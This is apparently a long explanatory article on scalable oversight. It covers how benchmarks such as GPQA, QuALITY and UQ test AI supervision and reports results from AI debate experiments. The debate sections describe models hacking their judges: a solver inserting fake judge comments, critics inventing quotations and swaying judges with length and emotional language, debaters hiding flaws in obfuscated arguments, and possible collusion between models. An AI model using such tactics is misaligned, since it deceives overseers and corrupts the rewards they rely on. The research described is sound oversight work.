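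The MMLU half of the experiment is now out of date. Models score above 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. That is higher than the estimated score for a committee of experts, so the test no longer meets sandwiching's requirement that experts outperform the model.

### Hiding the text from the judge

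Another way to create a gap in knowledge is to give the model a text that the judge cannot see. The *QuALITY* dataset suits this well, although Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test how well models read long documents. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many are old science fiction stories. Writers read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. They earned a bonus for questions that careful readers got right and skimmers got wrong. The skimmers had 40 seconds to search the passage and five more seconds to choose an answer. For about half of the final 6,737 questions, most skimmers chose a wrong answer.

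In Bowman's debates about these stories, the judge sees only short excerpts that the debaters choose. This setup takes little time, because a non-expert can become an expert by reading for half an hour. It also doesn't go out of date as models improve, because a person can't know what happens in a story they haven't read.

But the judge in such a test could understand the text if given it. One participant in the 2022 experiment found that asking the model for a quote containing the answer was the most reliable method. That often works for a story. Even for the harder questions, readers judged about three-quarters of the time that less than a third of the passage was enough to answer. A chemist who wants to know which molecule will work can't ask for a passage that contains the answer. Even if the model produced all the relevant data, the chemist might not be able to tell what followed from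 it.

### Questions that defeat clever outsiders

Bowman therefore wanted a test in which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges" would still need the debaters. David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA for this purpose and released it in 2023. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same subfield then confirmed that the questions could be answered, and people from other sciences spent tens of minutes trying to answer them with access to Google. Many of the questions rely on know-how that specialists rarely write down.

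According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts originally got 65% of the questions right and skilled outsiders got 34%. GPT-4 with web search got 39%, only slightly better than the outsiders it was meant to help, and Bowman said full trials of debate on GPQA would have to wait for better models.

GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, which has 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the whole approach obsolete because it relied on experts doing better than models.

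GPQA is still useful for testing oversight, because it has an answer key and most outsiders still can't answer the questions. A researcher can tell a strong model to argue for a wrong answer and see whether an outsider notices. But GPQA now offers few chances to catch the best models making mistakes of their own.

### When blind trust gets the best score

Models this good also make judge accuracy a misleading measure of how well an oversight method works. Someone who believed whatever GPT-6 Astra said about GPQA Diamond would be right 96% of the time, and a careful human judge who heard both sides of every question might do worse. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call the policy of always believing the model OpenTrust. It involves no oversight, but it could have higher judge accuracy than every oversight method.

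They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The agent score difference (ASD) is ln *p*<sub>true</sub> − ln *p*<sub>false</sub>, where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so a model does slightly better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0, so a model would gain nothing by being truthful, even if it already was.

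This is a better measure for safety, but it depends on models that lie when told to, and it assumes they lie about as well as a model that lies without being told to. Researchers also still need an answer key to know which side is lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that a method that does well in their test might work only on subjects where the truth is already available.

### Answers that exist but nobody has published

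A model's training text may contain a known answer. To prevent this, *First Proof* (2026) used ten research problems that its mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. They posted the solutions in encrypted form in February 2026 and let anyone try the problems for a week before revealing the solutions.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. About 30 specialists refereed the resulting 39 proofs without knowing which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable proof.

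The referees often noticed that the AI proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A reader without the right expertise could easily mistake such a proof for a thorough one. Two or three specialists had to read each proof, because some took a different route from the mathematicians' own solutions, so those solutions weren't enough to grade by.

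The problems were new to the models, but someone had solved each of them with a proof of at most eight pages.

Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check any solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one, and three other models later did so too. The grades are trustworthy, but supervisors least need a new method for questions like these, because a program can already check the answers.

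### Five hundred questions with no answer key

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that have no known answer and, in most cases, no program that could check one. It started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept popular ones that had gone unanswered for at least two years. Models then removed vague or easy questions, and people chose the final 500. Most are about science or mathematics.

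*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes three substitutes, one of which researchers usually rely on when they have no answer key: taking the answer a model gives most often, scoring answers with a model trained to predict quality, or asking a model to act as judge. Models' mistakes can affect all three. Nie and colleagues found that models used as simple judges were far too generous, especially to their own answers and those of models from the same company.

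They therefore built a stricter three-stage screen. A model first guesses the question from the answer alone and compares its guess with the real question, which catches answers that don't address the question. It then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and any failure rejects the answer.

To find out whether the screen worked, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers after all. They used Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. The most precise version of the screen required two models to agree, and its published scores on 500 answers work out to these numbers:

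| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen | 16 | 24 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 |

Screening raised the share of answers that were right from 13% to 40%, so most of the answers that passed were still wrong. The screen's verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time. More checking did not reliably improve the screen. In a version that used a single model, going from three rounds to five lowered the share of passed answers that were right from 31% to 26%.

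Answers to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions passed a screen of this kind. People could check the answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct one for 10. Answers often cited references that didn't exist, which the screen had missed.

Ten correct answers out of 91 checked probably understates the models' accuracy, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, and answers that were hard to judge were more likely to go unchecked. If all 53 unchecked answers were right, the share correct among all 144 would be 44%, and if none were, it would be 7%. The project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, has since added GPT-5 but still lists ten solved questions. GPT-5 passed the screen on 88 questions, more than any other model, but people have not yet confirmed any of its answers. This is better evidence that qualified checkers are scarce than of how accurate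 GPT-5 is.

### What a faultless record proves

Suppose experts do check *n* of a method's answers and find every one correct. The method might still have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, an error rate is ruled out if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest error rate that remains possible is then:

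$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is what a perfect score would establish on some of the tests above:

| Faultless answers | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 (one round of First Proof) | 26% |
| 100 (one participant's questions in the 2022 experiment) | 3.0% |
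| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,360 (the harder half of QuALITY) | 0.09% |

A claim that a method is wrong less than 1% of the time needs about 300 answers, all correct, to support it. If one is wrong, the claim needs about 475 answers in total. Only questions that the method answers count, so a method that abstains 60% of the time would need 750 questions to produce 300 answers.

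The last row is too optimistic because its bound assumes that the answers are independent. QuALITY's 6,737 questions come from only 381 passages, and a judge who misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. If the answers about each passage were either all right or all wrong, a perfect score on the whole set would count as only 381 results, which gives a bound of 0.8%.

The answer key also has to be more reliable than the method. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with no time limit, the readers' majority answer differed from the key on 6.5% of them. Some of these disagreements were probably the readers' mistakes, and others were probably errors in the key. If 1% of the key is wrong, a perfect method will appear to be wrong on 1% of the questions, so the key can't be used to show that the method's error rate is below 1%.

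### From questions people can check to questions they can't

Researchers can deal with all of that by spending more money. The harder requirement is that the test questions be a random sample of the questions people will use the method on. If experts can check only some of those questions, the sample comes only from the checkable ones, and the bound of 3/*n* applies only to them.

A chemist might test a method on 300 drugs whose trials have finished and find no mistakes. But people have written about these drugs, so the model may have read the results, and a judge may know enough about similar drugs to spot a bad argument. The method would have neither advantage with a molecule for a new disease, so it may be less reliable there.

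The screen for unsolved questions shows how much can change even when the method itself works just as well. It passed about 25% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. With 13% of the answers right to begin with, 40% of those that passed were right. On harder questions, where perhaps only 3% are right to begin with, the same screen would give:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.246}{0.03 \times 0.246 + 0.97 \times 0.055} \approx 12\%$$

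So a user who relied on the test's 40% would be far too trusting. In practice, the screen might also get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, since the models it uses also do worse on hard questions.

A model that has learned to say whatever a well-informed person would accept could pass any number of such tests, so running more of them doesn't help.

Researchers can use checkable questions to measure how quickly accuracy falls as the supervisor gets weaker or the model gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach, using games in which one model supervises another that is trying to get past it. Oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability between the two grew, though the size of the drop depended on the game. A method that is 99% reliable with a narrow gap is therefore likely to do worse with a wide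 one. Results at several gaps are more useful than a single score, but extending the trend to questions no human can answer is still a guess.

The most direct test is to record a method's answers now and score them when the results are known. A laboratory could do this with several hundred molecules that are about to go through trials. Because nobody could have checked the answers when the method gave them, they are a much fairer sample than old exam questions. But the sample isn't random, since researchers put only promising molecules through trials. And by the time 300 results were in, the model that gave the answers would be years out of date.

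## Does a debate between two models lead a judge to the truth?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a person who knows less than either of them. The person couldn't find the answer alone, but might be able to tell which argument holds up after each system has attacked the other's. In 2023, Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, adapted the proposal for language models.

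### How a debate works

In their version, a debate goes like this:

1. A human judge gets a question with two possible answers and doesn't know which is right.
2. Two models, usually copies of the same one, each argue for one of the answers. They have information or skills that the judge lacks.
3. They support their arguments with evidence the judge can check, such as quotations that a program has matched against the source.
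4. The judge reads the arguments and can question either debater. The conversation has no fixed structure.
5. The judge states a probability for each answer, or leaves the question unresolved if neither debater has made a compelling case.
6. Reinforcement learning rewards each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer.

Developers also train the judge, on questions with known answers.

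Debate rewards a debater only for winning, so it works only if telling the truth is the better way to win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states the condition as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose a debater's reward is simply the judge's confidence in its answer, which is now 50%. A lie would raise this to 80% if nobody exposed it, but being exposed would cut it to 10%. If the opponent exposes the lie with probability *q*, lying pays on average only if:

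$$0.8\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

If opponents catch most lies, training should steer debaters away from lying. If most lies survive, the same training teaches debaters to lie.

Suppose two models debate why a captain left the crew behind on a moon, in a story that only the debaters have read. The first debater argues that the ship was short of fuel, and the second that the captain wanted the salvage money. The first quotes the captain saying that there was only fuel for one. A program confirms the quotation, and the judge gives the fuel explanation a 75% probability. The second debater replies that the captain was talking to an insurance inspector, and quotes a later line in which the captain covers up a gauge that reads full. The judge asks the first debater why anyone would hide a full gauge if the ship had been short of fuel. The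 first debater has no passage that explains it and suggests that the captain was in shock. The judge ends the debate by lowering the probability of the fuel explanation to 10%.

Both quotations were genuine, but one was misleading, so checking them was not enough. The judge reached the truth because the money debater knew about the gauge and had a reason to bring it up.

Courts in Britain and the United States also rely on opposing sides to argue a case, and critics complain that the more skilful or better-funded side often wins. Michael and colleagues point out that two copies of the same model would be evenly matched. Other legal systems have a neutral magistrate investigate instead, but a model could do that job only if it already sought the truth, and getting models to do so is the problem debate is meant to solve.

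### Student debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset, and only the debaters could read the stories. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the judge decided when to end the debate.

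The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge questions the consultant before deciding whether to believe it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this setup as a worst case of RLHF, where a person rates a model's answer with nobody to contradict it.

The judge's score was:

$$S = \log_2 p \;-\; 0.05\,t$$

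Here *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50-50 and stops immediately scores −1. Judges score best on average by reporting their real confidence. Without the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 70% sure can expect to score −0.88 by saying so and −1.35 by claiming to be 95% sure.

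| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Only in debates between people did judges score better on average than they would have by answering 50-50 at the start. In the other sessions, judges were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost more points through long sessions and confident mistakes than they gained from what they learned.

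Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a lie knew which answer was right, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

Judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilful experts to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The table fits this, since replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. But neither change was statistically significant, and a more skilful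 debater with the wrong answer would also be better at misleading the judge.

Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In about a third of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that had convinced them.

In earlier experiments, one or two turns of debate did not significantly help judges, who could skim the story for 90 seconds. Debaters in those experiments faced at most one rebuttal. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, another round was always possible, so a debater could never count on having the last word.

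### Models as debaters

Bowman also reported early results from Anthropic, where researchers trained debaters and a judge based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's. During training, the judge's accuracy on the hidden stories rose from 73% to 78%, and the debaters gained 100 Elo points, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. That means that a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64% of the time:

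$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}} \approx 0.64$$

The judge was learning at the same time, so better debating may not have caused the rise in accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats this experiment as having failed to show a significant increase, and reports a later one in which training the debaters did raise accuracy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from experiments in which the judge cannot see the story being debated. The debaters had three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. With GPT-4-Turbo on both sides, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. When the judge was also a model, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

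Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without training them. They had a model generate up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, which hadn't seen the story, rated most convincing. This process never used the correct answers. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. The judge's accuracy fell when consultants became more persuasive.

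Human judges' confidence was also useful. Discarding verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Under the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.9, that would score +260 on 1,000 questions, which is better than never answering. These judges had practiced for five weeks, and the researchers had selected 21 of the original 30.

Khan and colleagues concede that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell. They also used models already trained towards honesty with RLHF, so a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to beat.

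### When nothing is hidden

A judge who can't see the story depends on the debaters even to learn what happens in it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. They tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each.

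Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But on most of the tasks where no source was hidden from the judge, it gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. On the tasks with a hidden source, debate helped, but no more than letting the judge read the source. Khan and colleagues had found a similar gap. A model that judged a debate about the story was 76% accurate, while one that read the story was 92.5% accurate.

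Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought consultancy was probably too easy for debate to beat, because the consultant had to argue for a falsehood half of the time. They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the model chose the right answer or the wrong one. When one side of a debate could choose its answer, the judge accepted right choices somewhat less often than in open consultancy, and wrong choices much less often. A model trained on the debate verdicts would therefore get less reward for its mistakes than one trained through open consultancy.

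### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models and let both sides choose their positions. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model, the critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

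The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and wrong ones. Macro-F1 matters here because stronger models are often right. If 60.8% of the solutions were right, a judge that always agreed would have 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100, because it would never identify a wrong solution.

Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairings:

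| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | How often the judge checked the work: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
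| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed set of the judge's correct verdicts. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge often summarised what the critic said instead of checking it.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more. These results also can't rule out that stronger models simply do better at everything.

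Where debate helped, it did so mostly by keeping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Adding a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit in the programming pairings where the researchers tried it, so the gain there came from the critic and not just from running another model. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

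Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems in June and found gains in five of eight pairings. They also measured how well the judge did with the solution alone, before anyone had argued for or against it. These are the macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for the five successful pairings:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
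|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

In logic and programming, debate beat both alternatives by a wide margin. In mathematics, much of debate's apparent gain arose because consultancy made the judge worse. With gpt-oss, the judge did no better after a debate than with the solution alone.

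The update also expresses less confidence that judges check the critic. With Qwen3.5-122B on the programming problems, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that knows more. If so, the judge has moved its trust from the proposer to the critic, and someone who cannot check the critic independently would gain little.

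One reader of the update objected that this was a "scaffolded grader", not an adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted the description. They wanted a fair comparison with a consultant that isn't forced to lie, and they plan to train models under both sets of rules.

### Training a model on the judge's verdicts

All of these gains could disappear once models learn what convinces the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in August. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF, except that a model does the rating. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

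In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether its answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first attacked the solution, and the judge voted after reading both. If the solver received *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. A single model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

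On problems the model hadn't trained on, peak accuracy was 72.6% with RLAIF and 74.7% with debate. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

The improvement of two percentage points is small, and it came from only four training runs with debate and three without. Debate's more important advantage is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas with RLAIF accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. Developers couldn't see this decline on questions without an answer key, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

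The judge also kept its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

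Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts all the right ones and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its coefficient is about 0.40 because it rejects only 5 of the wrong solutions. The coefficient fell steadily during RLAIF training but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

With no critic to contradict it, the solver had learned to impersonate the judge by inserting remarks into its solutions as if the judge were commenting on them. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate version, the solver didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

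Kenton and colleagues also tried a much weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal from the solver helped this judge, although it had made no difference with the ordinary one. The critic had started inventing quotations from the solution, and without a rebuttal the judge often believed them.

### The critic's bad habits

The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments to get these results. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, won almost every debate because length swayed the judge, and made the solver less accurate. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words stopped this but may also have left the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think a model trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it somehow.

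Even with the limit, the critic did not behave as an honest adviser should. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding reduced its reward.

In the accompanying post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is partly acceptable because, after training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic can act like a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case possible whether or not the client is guilty. It may even lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. This reasoning fits Bowman's goal less well, because there a person reads the debate to find out what is true, and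 a critic that lies freely would mislead the person whose judgement the method relies on.

Debate also depends on both models trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and training them in a way that never rewards collusion.

A separate experiment in 2026, which used easier mathematics problems, an open Qwen model in both roles and a weaker judge, had a worse result. The solver became more accurate, but the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to attack them in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would say that a solution seemed correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

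A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and depends on right answers earning more reward than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most of the right ones, but a solver still triples its chance of acceptance by being right. The judge's verdicts would still be too unreliable for people to depend on.

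Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the models and problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind model was more capable but still had a lot of room to improve at both solving and criticising. The tight limit on critiques may matter just as much, since the DeepMind critic also hacked its judge when there was no such limit.

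### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the early success depended on hiding the story from the judge. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but that was usually enough to settle the question. A debate can easily help a judge who knows nothing about the story, because even two biased debaters will bring up useful facts. It is harder to help a judge who can already see everything, because the debaters have to help with the reasoning.

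The hidden-story design still resembles real use in one way, since a model may know far more than its judge could read. But Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge, such as a pattern learned from very many examples, may not fit into a few quotations.

Forcing consultants to lie also affects the comparison. Let *h* be the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the truth, *d* the accuracy when the consultant argues for a falsehood, and *s* the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the truth. Overall accuracy is then:

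$$s\,h + (1-s)\,d$$

When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled judges 40% of the time, so *d* was 60%. With *s* at one half, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that *h* was about 88%. If the same consultants had argued for the truth 90% of the time, accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate, even though the judges would have been just as easy to fool.

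So consultancy with assigned answers is a poor guide to how often a usually honest model would mislead people. It is a better guide to what happens when a model is deceptive, which is when people most need oversight. Open consultancy has the opposite problem, because a judge can do well by trusting a good model and may never face one that is trying to deceive them.

A judge as good as the critic gains little from its objections, while a judge that is too weak can't tell a valid objection from a confident but invalid one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was useful when it was more knowledgeable than the judge but the judge could still check its claims.

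Another test by Kenton and colleagues shows how hard it can be to stay within that range. They trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to identify right and wrong solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A critic that can identify a wrong solution may still fail to convince a weaker judge.

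## What happens when an argument is too long for anyone to check?

Bowman's version of debate fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge to follow. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed a way around this in 2018. Their debaters split a long argument into parts and argue about one part at a time, so the judge only has to read the last part they argue about.

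Suppose two models disagree about how much of a drug will be left in a patient's blood after 1,000 minutes. The calculation has 1,000 steps, each computing the level at one minute from the level a minute earlier. One model has slipped in a false step, and the judge has time to check only one step.

The judge asks both models for the level at minute 500. If their answers match, the disagreement starts later, so the judge asks about minute 750. If their answers differ, it started earlier, so the judge asks about minute 250. Each round halves the stretch in dispute. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, ten rounds are enough to reach a single minute where the models agree about the level at the start and disagree about the level at the end. The judge checks that step and learns which model was wrong.

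### What debate can settle in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle an enormous class of questions, which computer scientists call PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. (Reasonable means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

Chess illustrates why this works. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within the next ten moves, counting both players' moves. With about 30 options at each move, the game could go about 590 trillion ways. But the judge can ask one debater to play White and the other to play Black, watch ten moves, and see whether White has won. If both debaters play perfectly, the result of that one game is the answer.

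The proof assumes that the debaters have the unlimited computing power needed for perfect play, that the judge answers the small questions correctly, and that one of the debaters argues for the correct answer. When the debaters are mediocre, the result of a single debate is weak evidence of which answer is correct.

On these assumptions the judge has remarkably little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied a shortcut called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation with *s* simple logical steps, the number of bits the judge reads is at most

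$$\log_2 s + 3$$

For an argument of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits: about 20 to identify the step the opponent named, one for the result the first debater claimed there, and two for the inputs to that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits.

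Bits are a poor measure of a person's effort, though. A step in the theorem is something like "both inputs are true, so the output is true", while a chemist might need an afternoon to decide whether a single experiment supports a claim. The theorem also still assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so the opponent can always find the false step.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

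An ordinary model could find the false step in the drug calculation by redoing the arithmetic, but it is easy to construct an argument where this method fails.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and splits this into 1,000 claims, each stating that no number in a certain range divides it. Together the ranges cover every candidate up to the square root, so exactly one claim is false. The honest debater can run a quick standard test and see that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can factor a number of this kind and size in practice.

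The honest debater can't find the false claim by halving, because it would have to know which half of the ranges contains the factor. If it picks a claim at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. Even if it guesses right, the range is still far too large to search, so it would have to guess again when the dishonest debater splits that range into another thousand. In the earlier example of a debater deciding whether to lie, lying was worthwhile only if the opponent exposed fewer than 43% of lies, so a 0.1% chance of exposure is too low to deter it.

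This is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims so that the opponent can't find the flaw even if it knows there is one. In the prime number example, a judge could learn to trust the quick test, but most questions have no such test.

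Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after Barnes had run experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Barnes kept finding flaws in the debate rules, fixing them and running more debates, until this problem appeared and the fixes stopped working. Dishonest debaters won by giving a complicated, plausible argument with many parts. Their opponents could say that the argument was muddled and probably wrong somewhere, but the dishonest debaters would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

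A judge can't tell an honest debater's 1,000 true claims from a liar's 999 true claims and one false one, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Accepting every argument the opponent can't refute would let liars win. Rejecting all such arguments would be safe, but it would make the method useless for any question that needs a long argument.

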